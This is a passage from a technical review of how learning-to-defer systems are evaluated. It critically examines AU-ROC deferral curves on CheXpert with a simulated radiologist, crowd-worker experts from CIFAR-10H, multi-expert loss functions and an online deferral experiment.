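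Mozannar and Sontag split CheXpert's program-labelled images by patient into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the "correct answer" on each of roughly 22,000 test images is whatever the program extracted from a report. Their curves don't use CheXpert's two radiologist-labelled sets, which are 200 patients labelled by the consensus of three radiologists and a hidden test set of 500 patients labelled by eight. For each finding, they left out the images the program was unsure about. A radiologist may well have hesitated over many of those images too, in which case the test set is missing some of the cases a hospital would most want to defer.

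### The simulated radiologist

One of the 14 labels records support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The simulated radiologist is right on each finding, independently, with probability $p$ when the X-ray shows a device and $q$ when it doesn't. Mozannar and Sontag reasoned that a patient with a device may have a medical history that the radiologist knows about. They tried values of $p$ from 0.7 to 1 and set $q$ to 0.5 (chance level for a yes-or-no question), 0.7 or, in one case, 0.8.

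This rule is more demanding for the rejector than the CIFAR-10 rule, which only required recognising the class. Learning to classify cardiomegaly doesn't in itself require detecting pacemakers. As with the CIFAR experts, though, the radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to how hard the image is.

The classifier was a DenseNet121, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two baselines, confidence comparison and selective prediction, trained for four passes over the data. Both used temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant so that its confidence matches how often it is right. The $L_{CE}$ system trained for three passes with ordinary cross-entropy and one with $L_{CE}$. For each finding, Mozannar and Sontag chose the weight $\alpha$ that gave the best team score on the validation set.

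### How the curves are made

The score is AU-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that an image with the finding gets a higher score than an image without it, counting ties as half, which is also the definition in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of chest X-ray models for tuberculosis. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Mozannar and Sontag built each curve as follows:

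1. Give every test image a deferral score. For $L_{CE}$ this is the deferral output minus the larger of the two class outputs, $g_\perp-\max(g_0,g_1)$. For confidence comparison it is the estimated chance that the radiologist is right minus the classifier's confidence, and for selective prediction it is one minus the classifier's confidence.
2. Sort the test images by this score.
3. For each whole number $c$ up to 100, put the threshold at the $c$-th percentile. The classifier keeps the $c$% of images with the lowest scores and the radiologist answers the rest.
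4. Pool the two sets of answers, compute the AU-ROC over all test images, and plot it against $c$.

At $c=70$, for example, the classifier would label about 15,400 of 22,000 images and the radiologist would label the other 6,600. The curve runs from $c=0$, where the radiologist labels every image, to $c=100$, where the classifier does.

AU-ROC requires a score for every image, but a radiologist only answers yes or no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, a radiologist who is right on 70% of images with the finding and 70% of those without it has an AU-ROC of 0.7. In the mixed team, each of the radiologist's mistakes puts an image at the very top or bottom of the ranking, which lowers AU-ROC more than a low-confidence mistake by the classifier. The radiologist and the classifier therefore affect the team's AU-ROC differently even when they are equally accurate.

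Pooling doctors' answers can also distort comparisons with a classifier's ROC curve, which plots how many true cases the classifier finds against how many false alarms it raises. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) shows that the pooled result can fall below the curve even when the doctors are better than the machine, because doctors set different cutoffs for calling a case positive.

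### The lead at the best point and the average lead

For a radiologist with $p=1$ and $q=0.7$, the $L_{CE}$ curve was above both baselines at every coverage level on all five findings. Its peak was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of confidence comparison, depending on the finding. The error bars come from ten runs over the simulated radiologist's random answers, so they don't show how much the curves would vary with retraining.

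Mozannar and Sontag also report results for seven versions of the radiologist. Their table labels the pairs $(p,q)$ but always lists the smaller number first, as in (0.5, 1), although the text sets $p\geq q$. The letters in the heading seem to be reversed. The row (0.7, 1) supports this reading, because its best-point leads are within 0.003 of those in the text for $q=0.7$ and $p=1$. The table below uses the corrected order and averages their figures over the five findings. Each lead is the AU-ROC of $L_{CE}$ minus that of confidence comparison.

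| Right with a device ($p$) | Right without ($q$) | Lead averaged over all coverages | Lead at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

Mozannar and Sontag conclude that their method's advantage grows with the difference between $p$ and $q$. For the lead at the best point, this holds only while $q$ stays fixed. With $q=0.7$, that lead grows from 0.007 to 0.015 to 0.027 as $p$ rises. But with $p=1$, lowering $q$ from 0.7 to 0.5 widens the difference and cuts the lead from 0.027 to 0.018. The average lead doesn't consistently grow with the difference even when $q$ is fixed. With $q=0.5$, it is smallest at $p=1$, where the radiologist's skill varies most.

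The average lead and the best-point lead can differ widely, as the row for 0.7 and 0.5 shows. On cardiomegaly, the average lead for this radiologist was 0.032 and the best-point lead was 0.002. A radiologist who is right at most 70% of the time is probably less accurate than the classifier, so the best policy is to defer very little. Most of the average lead then comes from coverages at which the team sends many images to a radiologist who is only guessing.

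### A radiologist with no pattern to learn

When $p$ and $q$ are both 0.7, the radiologist is equally accurate on every image. The ideal rejector then defers whenever the classifier's confidence is below 0.7, and sorting images by that confidence is enough to draw the curve. Selective prediction does this and, as expected, performed the same as confidence comparison here. For the other radiologists, $L_{CE}$'s lead over selective prediction was about twice its lead over confidence comparison.

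$L_{CE}$ still led. Its average lead ranged from 0.001 (pleural effusion) to 0.024 (cardiomegaly), and its best-point lead ranged from 0.003 to 0.010. About two-thirds of the average lead and about a quarter of the best-point lead remained, compared with the radiologist who has $p=1$ and $q=0.7$. The remaining lead can't come from learning where the radiologist is good.

One candidate is the tuning of $\alpha$. Mozannar and Sontag chose it to maximise the team's AU-ROC on each finding. The only comparable setting in the baselines was selective prediction's threshold, which doesn't affect a curve that covers every threshold.

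The metric is another possible explanation. Deferring the least confident cases is ideal for accuracy when the expert is uniform, but not necessarily for AU-ROC. Mozannar and Sontag noticed that selective prediction never deferred an image that the classifier had called negative. Most images lack any given finding, so the network becomes very confident in its negative answers. An image with an enlarged heart that the network confidently calls normal therefore stays with the classifier and lowers the AU-ROC. At coverages below 50% on cardiomegaly, the AU-ROC on kept images was at least 0.2 higher for $L_{CE}$ than for selective prediction, even though selective prediction was more accurate on the images it kept.

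Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found a similar failure in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, which trained models on real hospital records and chest X-rays to detect 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model, MedFuse, had an AU-ROC of 0.739 on all patients. Its selective AU-ROC, which summarises AU-ROC as the least confident cases are removed, was only 0.705, although removing those cases should have improved performance. The model's calibration error was about 2% overall but averaged 49% on patients who had the condition being predicted. Lechuga López and colleagues also found that selective AU-ROC collapses at extreme thresholds, where almost all the remaining patients belong to one class.

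AU-ROC also doesn't reflect the workload from false alarms when a disease is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which covers a challenge on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, makes this criticism of both AU-ROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AU-PR, which tracks what share of flagged images have the disease). If 1% of patients are ill and a system wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, it raises nearly five false alarms for every ill patient, yet its AU-ROC would be the same if half the patients were ill.

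### Less data and hidden image parts

Mozannar and Sontag repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, using the radiologist with $p=1$ and $q=0.7$. $L_{CE}$ stayed ahead and kept improving with more data, while the baselines levelled off. The improvement came from the classifier doing better on the images it kept, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment at $k=5$. The radiologist's results on deferred images hardly changed.

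The labels in CheXpert come from radiologists who looked at the same X-rays as the network. With enough data, a large network could therefore learn to reproduce them and would never need to defer. To rule this out, Mozannar and Sontag hid the left part of every X-ray during training and testing. All methods got much worse, but the gap between them remained. They also trained on whole images and erased a random rectangle, covering 10% to 66% of the image, at test time. The gap between methods stayed constant in AU-PR but shrank in AU-ROC.

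These experiments did not involve a real radiologist. In their 2020 conference slides, Mozannar and Sontag listed an evaluation with real radiologists' data as ongoing work, and the 2023 benchmark includes chest X-rays that radiologists labelled.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

An invented example illustrates the choices behind these curves. It has 1,000 X-rays, 600 easy and 400 hard. The classifier is right on 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the human is right on 92% and 88%. The example uses system accuracy instead of AU-ROC. In the last column, the human is instead right on only 70% of the hard cases.

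| | Human right on 88% of hard cases | Human right on 70% of hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers everything | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| Human answers everything | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Human answers the 400 hard cases | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Classifier's accuracy on the 600 cases it keeps | 98% | 98% |

The classifier alone gets $588+280=868$ cases right, the stronger human alone gets $552+352=904$, and the team gets $588+352=940$ when the hard cases go to the human. Deferral is attractive here because the team beats both of its members. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) found the same pattern in experiments with a different kind of rejector, which defers when the model cannot narrow its answer down enough. Accuracy approached that of the best expert at one end of the coverage range and that of the model at the other, and it was higher than both in between.

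With the weaker human, the team gets 868 right, the same as the classifier alone, even though the human reads 400 X-rays. In both columns, the classifier's accuracy rises from 86.8% on all cases to 98% on the cases it keeps, so that measure alone doesn't show whether deferring helps the team.

The example also assumes that the human is equally accurate on the 400 hard cases whether they arrive alone or mixed with easy ones, and recorded answers cannot confirm this.

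### Accuracy on kept cases

Research on selective prediction usually plots selective risk, the error rate on the cases the model keeps, against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under this risk-coverage curve (AURC) as a popular summary. AURC is a fair measure of how well a model detects its likely errors, but it doesn't measure the performance of the human-model team because it doesn't include the human's answers.

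*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence errors, even for selective classification, the task it was designed for. The selective risk at each coverage is the number of errors among the kept cases divided by the number of kept cases. An error on the most confident case therefore raises the risk at every coverage, including those where very few cases are kept. With 1,000 cases, it adds $\frac{1}{1000}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{1000}\right)\approx 0.0075$ to the area. An error on the 500th most confident case adds about 0.0007, roughly a tenth as much.

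Traub and colleagues proposed the generalized risk, which divides by all cases instead of only the kept ones. The same two errors then add 0.0010 and 0.0005. In the worked example, at 60% coverage, the selective risk is $12/600=2\%$ and the generalized risk is $12/1000=1.2\%$. In a benchmark of 13 confidence measures on six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of methods on five.

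*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares a model's accuracy at each coverage with that of a perfect ordering, which accepts all the model's correct answers before any wrong one. In the worked example, the classifier is right on 86.8% of cases, so at 60% coverage a perfect ordering would make no errors, while the classifier's accuracy is 2 points lower. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, adds that rescaling the confidences cannot close the gap to the perfect ordering if it leaves their order unchanged.

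For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling doesn't change how the classifier ranks images by confidence, so it can't have changed which images the 2020 selective prediction baseline deferred. It can change which images the confidence comparison baseline defers, because that method rescales two confidences separately before taking their difference. That baseline's performance therefore depends partly on how well its confidences are calibrated.

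### Thresholds that use the test data

The thresholds for the 2020 curves are percentiles of the test images' own scores. This guarantees exact coverage but not much else, since setting them doesn't use the correct answers. A hospital would have to set the threshold on earlier images, and coverage would then drift if the mix of patients changed.

Picking the best point on the curve uses the correct answers for the test images. With thousands of images, the optimism this introduces is probably small, and every method gets the same advantage. The more serious problem is that each method's best point can be at a different coverage. A lead of 0.043 could separate a team that defers half its images from one that defers a tenth. Mozannar and Sontag's guide for practitioners, in their paper's appendix, recommends choosing the threshold on validation data. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring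 Systems* (2024) describes the same procedure for systems with no limit on deferral.

Two papers from October 2026 show how results can change when the threshold is chosen on separate data. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares ways of catching flawed mathematical solutions, and its main results use thresholds chosen on the evaluation set. An appendix repeats part of the comparison with thresholds chosen on 100 other solutions, all valid, to reject at most 5% of valid ones. One method counts how many of 16 votes reject a solution. Its threshold was set at "more than 16", so it never rejected a solution. The paper's own method caught 45 of 58 flawed solutions and wrongly rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. The samples are small, but an evaluation at the best threshold could not have revealed that voting was useless under this rule.

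*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) found that models that rank cases about equally well can behave quite differently once the threshold is fixed. On one task, two models had AU-ROCs of 0.865 and 0.846 for separating the cases to reject from the rest, but with thresholds from 60 calibration examples, they caught 33.9% and 45.0% of the cases they should have rejected. A threshold set to allow at most 5% false rejections on the calibration data sometimes allowed more on the test data, such as 5.8% on another task.

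### Averages and end points

Averaging a curve over all coverages avoids picking a favourable point, but it gives equal weight to coverages that nobody would use. Suppose the human in the worked example has time for only 200 of the 1,000 cases. If the rejector sends hard cases first, the team reaches $868+200\times(0.88-0.70)=904$ correct answers, or 90.4%, and cannot reach the 94.0% at the best point. This rejector is 2.9 points better than one that defers at random when averaged over all coverages, but only 1.4 points better over the range the human has time for, from no deferral to 20%.

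*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025), where a small language model passes questions to a larger one, deals with this by also computing the area for deferral rates up to 20% and up to 40%. It reports the deferral rate at which each method reaches the same accuracy too, which is easier to convert into hours of work. A hospital could ask how many X-rays the radiologist must read for the team to reach, say, 93% accuracy.

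Another problem is that the area under the curve mostly reflects its end points, which are how good the classifier and the human are alone, so areas from studies with different experts aren't comparable. In the worked example, random deferral gives a straight line from 86.8% to 90.4%, averaging 88.6%, while a rejector that sends hard cases first averages 91.5%. With a human who never makes mistakes, even random deferral would average 93.4%. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) partly corrects for this by reporting the percentage improvement over a random rejector. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) builds its curves by sorting and cutting, as in 2020, and plots the random line for comparison.

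The lines also do not always share their end points. Every method in the CheXpert experiment had the same simulated radiologist at zero coverage, but the $L_{CE}$ system had its own classifier, trained with a different last step. Some of its lead near full coverage could come from that classifier being better on its own.

An upper limit for the curve is harder to draw when the expert is a person than when it is a model. *Gatekeeper* (2025) defines an ideal curve for a small model that defers to a large one. The small model defers exactly the questions it would get wrong, so accuracy rises until it reaches the large model's accuracy and then stays flat. This limit holds only if the large model correctly answers every question the small one gets right. In the worked example, the limit would be 90.4%, but sending the hard cases to the human exceeds it by 3.6 points.

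Choosing the deferral rates before looking at the results avoids most of these problems. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) did this in a pre-registered analysis with four fixed rates and 1,218 test prompts, although it deferred cases to a larger model, not a person. At each rate, the analysis compared a deferral rule learned on validation data with deferring the answers in which the small model had the least confidence. It detected no difference at any of the four rates, and every interval for the difference in combined accuracy lay between a loss of 0.48 points and a gain of 0.41.

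## CIFAR-10H: labels from crowd workers

CIFAR-10H contains about fifty crowd workers' labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Its labeling mistakes were made by people, whereas those of the class-limited expert and the simulated radiologist were specified by a programmer. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), where they fine-tuned image networks on the crowd's labels. Researchers who study deferral later used it as a source of expert labels.

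About 2,700 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the labels. Each of the 10,000 images has fifty labels, 500,000 in total, so the average worker labelled about 185 images, or less than 2% of the set. CIFAR-10H therefore has a lot of information about how people in general see each image but very little about any one person. This leaves a rejector almost no data for learning one worker's strengths, and every study in this section had to work around that.

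### The average annotator

In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag created an expert label for each image by drawing one of its fifty labels at random. If 40 workers called an image a cat and 10 called it a dog, the expert label is "cat" with probability 0.8. They measured accuracy against CIFAR-10's official class, not a consensus label. Over 100 repetitions, the expert's accuracy averaged 95.22%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points. It was 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. The 2023 benchmark also samples from the fifty labels.

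The sampled annotator doesn't answer like any actual person. Its chance of being right on an image is the average over the crowd, $e(x)=\frac1n\sum_j e_j(x)$, where $e_j(x)$ is worker $j$'s own chance. Averaging removes the differences between workers that a rejector could use. Suppose one worker is right on 99% of cat photographs and another on 83%, and the classifier is 93% sure of its answer on a cat photograph. The workers' average is 91%, so the ideal rejector keeps the image and the team is right 93% of the time. If the rejector could tell which worker was on duty, it would defer only to the first, and the team would be right $(0.99+0.93)/2=96\%$ of the time. For any crowd, knowing who is on duty never lowers the ideal team's accuracy, because the average of the larger of two numbers is never less than the larger of their averages.

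Evaluating with a sampled annotator thus underestimates how much a system could gain by knowing its expert. It also does not account for the hundreds or thousands of labels the system would need from the same person to gain that knowledge.

### Learning from 5,000 expert labels

Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10H to test learning to defer when the expert has labelled only a small part of the data, as is likely in hospitals and moderation teams. They trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which had official classes but no expert labels, and on a random half of the 10,000 test images, which had both. They tested on the other half and repeated the random split ten times.

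They adapted $L_{CE}$ to this in two ways. In the imputed version, a separate model learns from the 5,000 doubly labelled images to predict whether the expert will be wrong. Its predictions replace the missing expert labels on the other 50,000, and the deferral system trains on all the images. These predictions are enough because $L_{CE}$ depends only on whether the expert is right. In the two-step version, the network first trains on the 50,000 images and then learns when to defer from the 5,000. The baseline was confidence comparison, with a classifier trained on the 50,000 images and a model of the expert trained on the 5,000.

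With 95.22% accuracy, the expert makes only about 240 mistakes on 5,000 images, and everything the systems learned about human error came from those.

The table gives the results in percent. The human's accuracy on deferred images follows from the other figures.

| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier on kept images | Human on deferred images | Human answers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
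| $L_{CE}$, imputed | 96.29 | 51.67 | 99.2 | 93.2 | 483 |
| $L_{CE}$, two-step | 96.03 | 60.81 | 98.11 | 92.8 | 392 |
| Confidence comparison | 95.09 | 79.48 | 96.09 | 91.2 | 205 |
| Human alone | 95.22 | 0 | – | 95.2 | 1,000 |

Mozannar and Sontag report that the imputed version beats confidence comparison by 1.2 points, several times the spread between splits (0.25 points for the imputed version and 0.40 for confidence comparison). The imputed version is 1.07 points better than asking the human about every image, and confidence comparison is 0.13 points worse, which is no real difference.

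Confidence comparison matches the human's accuracy while using the human on a fifth of the images. Per 1,000 images, the imputed system gets 12 more right but needs 278 more human answers, or about 23 for each extra correct image. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a human answer, which the experiment sets to zero. The experiment also compares each system at its own operating point, so the accuracy of the $L_{CE}$ systems at 79% coverage is unknown.

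With the imputed system, the human is right on 93.2% of the deferred images, compared with 95.2% of the whole set. The class-limited expert did better on the deferred images than on the whole set, because the rejector could find images from the classes that the expert knew. On CIFAR-10H, the images that the classifier finds hard are also harder for people, as one would expect with small, blurry photographs. The team is still more accurate than the human alone, because the classifier is right on 99.2% of the images it keeps, and the human would have been right on about 97.1% of them. Multiplying that difference by the coverage gives the 1.07-point gain.

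A stronger classifier would make the human even less useful. The fully tuned WideResNet gets 96.2% without a human, within a tenth of a point of the imputed system. A team built on that network might do better than either, but these results don't show how much it would gain.

### How extra experts can break a loss

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems with $J$ experts, where the rejector also chooses which expert to ask. The ideal rule is almost the same as with one expert. It defers to the expert most likely to be right, whose probability of being right is $\max_j e_j(x)$, unless the classifier's best guess is at least as likely to be right. Most losses for this problem extend the single-expert ones by giving the network one score per class and one per expert, and making all $K+J$ scores compete.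 Montreuil and colleagues argue that this competition causes problems during training, even when the loss is consistent.

Additive cross-entropy is the direct extension of $L_{CE}$. It adds one term for every expert who got the case right:

$$L_{add}=-\log p_y-\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\log p_{\perp j}.$$

Each additional correct expert increases an image's weight in the loss. If $c$ experts are right, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of output $i$ is $(1+c)\,p_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the correct class or one of the correct experts. With six of eight experts right, the image has seven times the weight it has in ordinary cross-entropy. Images that every expert gets right are mostly easy, so training concentrates on them at the expense of the borderline images, where the decision to defer matters.

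The ideal outputs also get very close together as workers are added. For $L_{add}$ they are $\eta_i/(1+\sum_j e_j)$ for class $i$ and $e_j/(1+\sum_j e_j)$ for expert $j$. If an image's class is certain and each worker is right 95% of the time, then with one worker, the network should put 51.3% on the correct class and 48.7% on deferring. With 20 workers, it should put 5.00% on the class and 4.75% on each worker. The class still ranks first, but a network trained on a finite sample can easily get the order wrong when the gap is a quarter of a point. Narasimhan and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 with a penalty for deferring.

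PiCCE, a loss that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes the inflation by adding a term for only one correct expert per image, the one with the highest current score. The other correct experts count as wrong answers. Because all scores share the same total probability, every training step lowers the scores of these experts even though they were right. An expert who starts with a slightly higher score keeps being selected, and the gap between that expert and the others grows. Montreuil and colleagues tested PiCCE with two simulated experts, one of them a rare specialist. When both were right, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist, while a system trained with their own loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

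Mao, Mohri and Zhong proposed another loss in 2025, which Montreuil and colleagues label Mao25. It is one minus the total probability on the correct class and every expert who was right. Because only the total matters, a network can bring the loss close to zero by putting almost all the probability on one good expert. The gradient on the correct class's score is also proportional to $p_y$, which is close to zero once the probability has moved to the experts, so the classifier then gets almost no training.

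The asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues, extended to many experts, estimates the right quantities when data is unlimited. But it computes each expert's estimated accuracy partly from the class scores, so errors in predicting the experts also change the class scores, and more experts means more such errors. The one-vs-all loss avoids these interactions. According to Montreuil and colleagues, however, it can give several classes a probability above one half each, which makes the classifier's confidence hard to compare with an expert's.

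Their alternative, the decoupled loss, keeps the two problems apart. A softmax over the classes alone gives $p$, and a separate yes-or-no output $u_j$ estimates whether expert $j$ will be right:

$$L_{dec}=-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\log(1-u_j)\Big).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the experts count in training. The system uses the classifier's prediction if $\max_i p_i\geq\max_j u_j$ and otherwise asks the expert with the highest $u_j$.

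The decoupled loss is very nearly confidence comparison, the 2019 baseline that $L_{CE}$ was meant to replace. It differs in having several experts and in letting the classifier and the expert outputs share the lower layers of one network. If those layers are frozen, the two parts train independently and the classifier cannot adapt to the experts. Montreuil and colleagues did not use confidence comparison as a baseline.

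### The comparison on simulated pools

Montreuil and colleagues first compared the losses on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. They trained a 12-layer residual network from scratch and added 8, 16 or 32 experts. For each image, a single random number determined which experts were right. The best expert was right about 70% of the time, each additional expert was one percentage point less accurate, and whenever a weaker expert was right, all the stronger ones were right too. The ideal system therefore defers only to the best expert, and only when the classifier's confidence is below about 70%.

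The table gives percentages for 8, 16 and 32 experts, averaged over four runs. Classifier accuracy covers all images, including those the system would defer.

| Loss | System accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8 / 91.9 / 91.9 | 90.9 / 90.9 / 90.8 | 96.1 / 96.1 / 95.7 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 / 89.0 / 88.0 | 87.5 / 85.9 / 84.4 | 85.7 / 82.9 / 79.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 / 86.0 / 85.9 | 88.8 / 89.5 / 88.0 | 61.6 / 63.3 / 63.6 |
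| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 / 82.7 / 78.3 | 83.1 / 77.2 / 68.0 | 77.4 / 66.2 / 48.4 |
| Additive cross-entropy | 81.5 / 79.0 / 71.2 | 90.2 / 89.5 / 87.2 | 52.9 / 50.2 / 30.5 |
| Mao25 | 70.3 / 70.3 / 70.3 | 10.5 / 11.1 / 10.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Classifier alone | 91.0 / 91.1 / 90.8 | 91.0 / 91.1 / 90.8 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

Only the decoupled system beat the classifier alone, by about one point. The others deferred too much, and every unnecessary deferral went to an expert who was right at most 70% of the time. With 32 experts, the additive cross-entropy classifier was still right on 87.2% of the images, but the system used its answer for less than a third of them. Mao25 deferred every image, and its classifier was no better than guessing among the ten classes.

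Two details slightly favour the decoupled loss. The scores come from the same 5,000 validation images that Montreuil and colleagues used to pick the best training epoch, and they tuned the weight of the expert terms on those images for the decoupled loss only. Neither detail could produce a gap of 10 or 20 points, but the decoupled loss's lead of about one point over the classifier alone is less secure.

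### The comparison on individual crowd workers

The second comparison used individual crowd workers from CIFAR-10H as experts. Montreuil and colleagues kept only workers who had labelled at least 200 images and drew 5, 10 or 20 of them at random, repeating each draw five times. They trained the network on the CIFAR-10 training set, froze it, and then trained only a final layer for each loss. They split the 10,000 images with crowd labels into 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

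A worker with 200 labels has seen only 2% of these images, about 120 in the training part and 40 in the test part. The losses need an answer from every expert on every image, so Montreuil and colleagues filled in a "smoothed class-prior prediction" for the images a worker never saw. They used Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary answer per class to the counts so that no class has probability zero.

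The filled-in labels must have depended on the image's correct class, or on something closely tied to it. The phrase could mean that they used only how often the worker picked each class overall, but such labels would ignore the image and be right about 10% of the time. Deferring everything to five such workers could not reach 95%, as Mao25 did by deferring everything.

In that case, most of the individual workers' labels are simulated. At best, a filled-in label reflects the worker's accuracy on each class, estimated from about 20 images per class. An estimate of 95% from 20 images has a standard error of about 5 points, nearly as large as the gap between the whole crowd's accuracy on cats and on horses. About 98% of the labels don't reflect how workers differ on particular images.

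The results for 5, 10 and 20 workers, in percent, were:

| Loss | System accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 96.0 / 95.8 / 96.1 | 89.2 / 89.2 / 88.9 | 51.7 / 51.7 / 53.0 |
| One-vs-all | 95.9 / 95.4 / 95.6 | 88.9 / 79.9 / 89.0 | 37.5 / 28.5 / 33.5 |
| PiCCE | 95.4 / 95.7 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 89.0 / 89.0 | 39.0 / 40.0 / 39.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 95.9 / 95.2 / 94.9 | 89.0 / 74.7 / 47.0 | 34.1 / 17.0 / 0.2 |
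| Additive cross-entropy | 95.3 / 95.2 / 95.1 | 88.9 / 88.8 / 74.2 | 24.8 / 24.8 / 18.3 |
| Mao25 | 95.0 / 94.8 / 94.8 | 11.6 / 7.7 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Classifier alone | 88.9 / 88.9 / 88.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 88.8 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The losses rank in nearly the same order with crowd workers as with simulated experts. The decoupled loss is first and Mao25 last at every pool size in both tables, and the order in between differs only by a few swaps. The gap between the best and worst losses is much smaller with crowd workers: 1.0 point with five of them, or 20 of the 2,000 test images, compared with 21.5 points with eight simulated experts.

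In the simulated pools, the classifier was right 91% of the time and the experts at most 70%, so deferring too often hurt system accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the classifier is right 89% of the time and the workers about 95%, so a system can defer every image, never learn to classify, and still score about 95%. Mao25 did this. Its system accuracy alone makes it look like a working deferral system, but its coverage and classifier accuracy show that the workers labelled every image and the classifier never learned the task.

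With 20 workers, the asymmetric softmax's classifier was right 47.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 43.5 points across the five draws, so it must have worked well in some runs and failed almost completely in others. System accuracy changed by only a point because the workers compensated for the classifier's errors.

Montreuil and colleagues write that the decoupled loss's advantage over one-vs-all grows with the pool, from 0.1 points with 5 workers to 0.5 with 20. Its lead over whichever loss came second was 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 points. These differences are too small to establish a trend, or a winner among the top few losses on system accuracy, because results varied by 0.2 to 0.8 points between draws of workers, and a single accuracy near 96% on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The evidence for the decoupled loss is better on coverage. It kept about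 52% of the images, compared with about 40% for the next best loss, and its system was at least as accurate.

They also ran a third comparison, on tabular forest cover data, with five trained models as the experts. Again, only the decoupled system beat the classifier alone, scoring 93.4% against 92.9%, while the other losses scored between 87.7% and 90.8%. All five experts had answered every case, so no missing answers had to be filled in. This supports the claim that the older losses can hurt performance with several experts, but it provides no evidence about people.

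### Adding noise until the workers disagree

For *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) needed experts who differ from one another. In their setting, cases arrive one at a time, and the system learns from feedback after each one. The feedback shows only whether the answerer it chose was right, so the system has to try out experts to learn what they are good at.

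For their CIFAR-10H experiment, Dang and colleagues sorted the crowd labels into three groups and treated each group as one expert, who answers with a label drawn at random from the group. Without further changes, each expert would have been right about 95% of the time on every kind of image, leaving few differences for the algorithm to discover. They added noise "to model heterogeneous expertise". The first expert stayed reliable on frogs, horses, ships and trucks, the second on airplanes, automobiles, birds and trucks, and the third on automobiles, birds, cats and deer. With the noise, the three were right on 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2% of the images.

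These figures match an expert who guesses at random among all ten classes whenever an image is outside the four reliable ones, since $0.4\times95.2\%+0.6\times10\%=44.1\%$. This is the class-limited expert from 2020 with real human mistakes on four classes. Those mistakes make the expert wrong on about 2% of all images, and the guessing makes it wrong on another 54%.

Dang and colleagues also made the classifier's job harder, "to make expert consultation meaningful", by adding random noise to the pixels of its images. The crowd workers had labelled the clean photographs, so these experts in effect saw better images than the classifier did.

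They compared their algorithm with a simple rule that lets the classifier answer when its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise picks one of the three experts at random. The algorithm was right on 65.2% of cases and the rule on 61.5%. With a penalty of 0.05 for each deferral, the algorithm's average loss was 0.395, compared with 0.413 for the rule. The algorithm was also much better at choosing experts. The three experts were right on 73%, 80% and 58% of the cases it sent them, compared with 42%, 35% and 43% under random choice.

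The algorithm also deferred far more often than the simple rule, sending 94.8% of cases to the three experts, compared with 55.4%. It had learned which expert to choose but had learned little about when to leave a case to the classifier. Calculated as in the 2020 table, the accuracy of the simple rule's classifier was about 88% on the cases it kept, which is better than any of the three experts did under the algorithm. The algorithm deferred most of those cases to experts who were right 68% of the time on average.

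The experiment tests whether an algorithm can learn from limited feedback which experts are good at what, and noise with a known structure is useful for that. But it cannot show how much such an algorithm would add with the real annotators. Without the added noise, any one of the three experts would have been right on about 95% of the images, about 30 points more than the system achieved with it.

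## Hate-speech tweets with a simulated expert and with sampled annotators

Researchers have tested learning to defer on one collection of tweets, first with a simulated expert and later with labels from real annotators. Both tests used the same tweets and correct labels, so any change in the ranking of the losses must come from the expert or from how the researchers trained and tested the systems.

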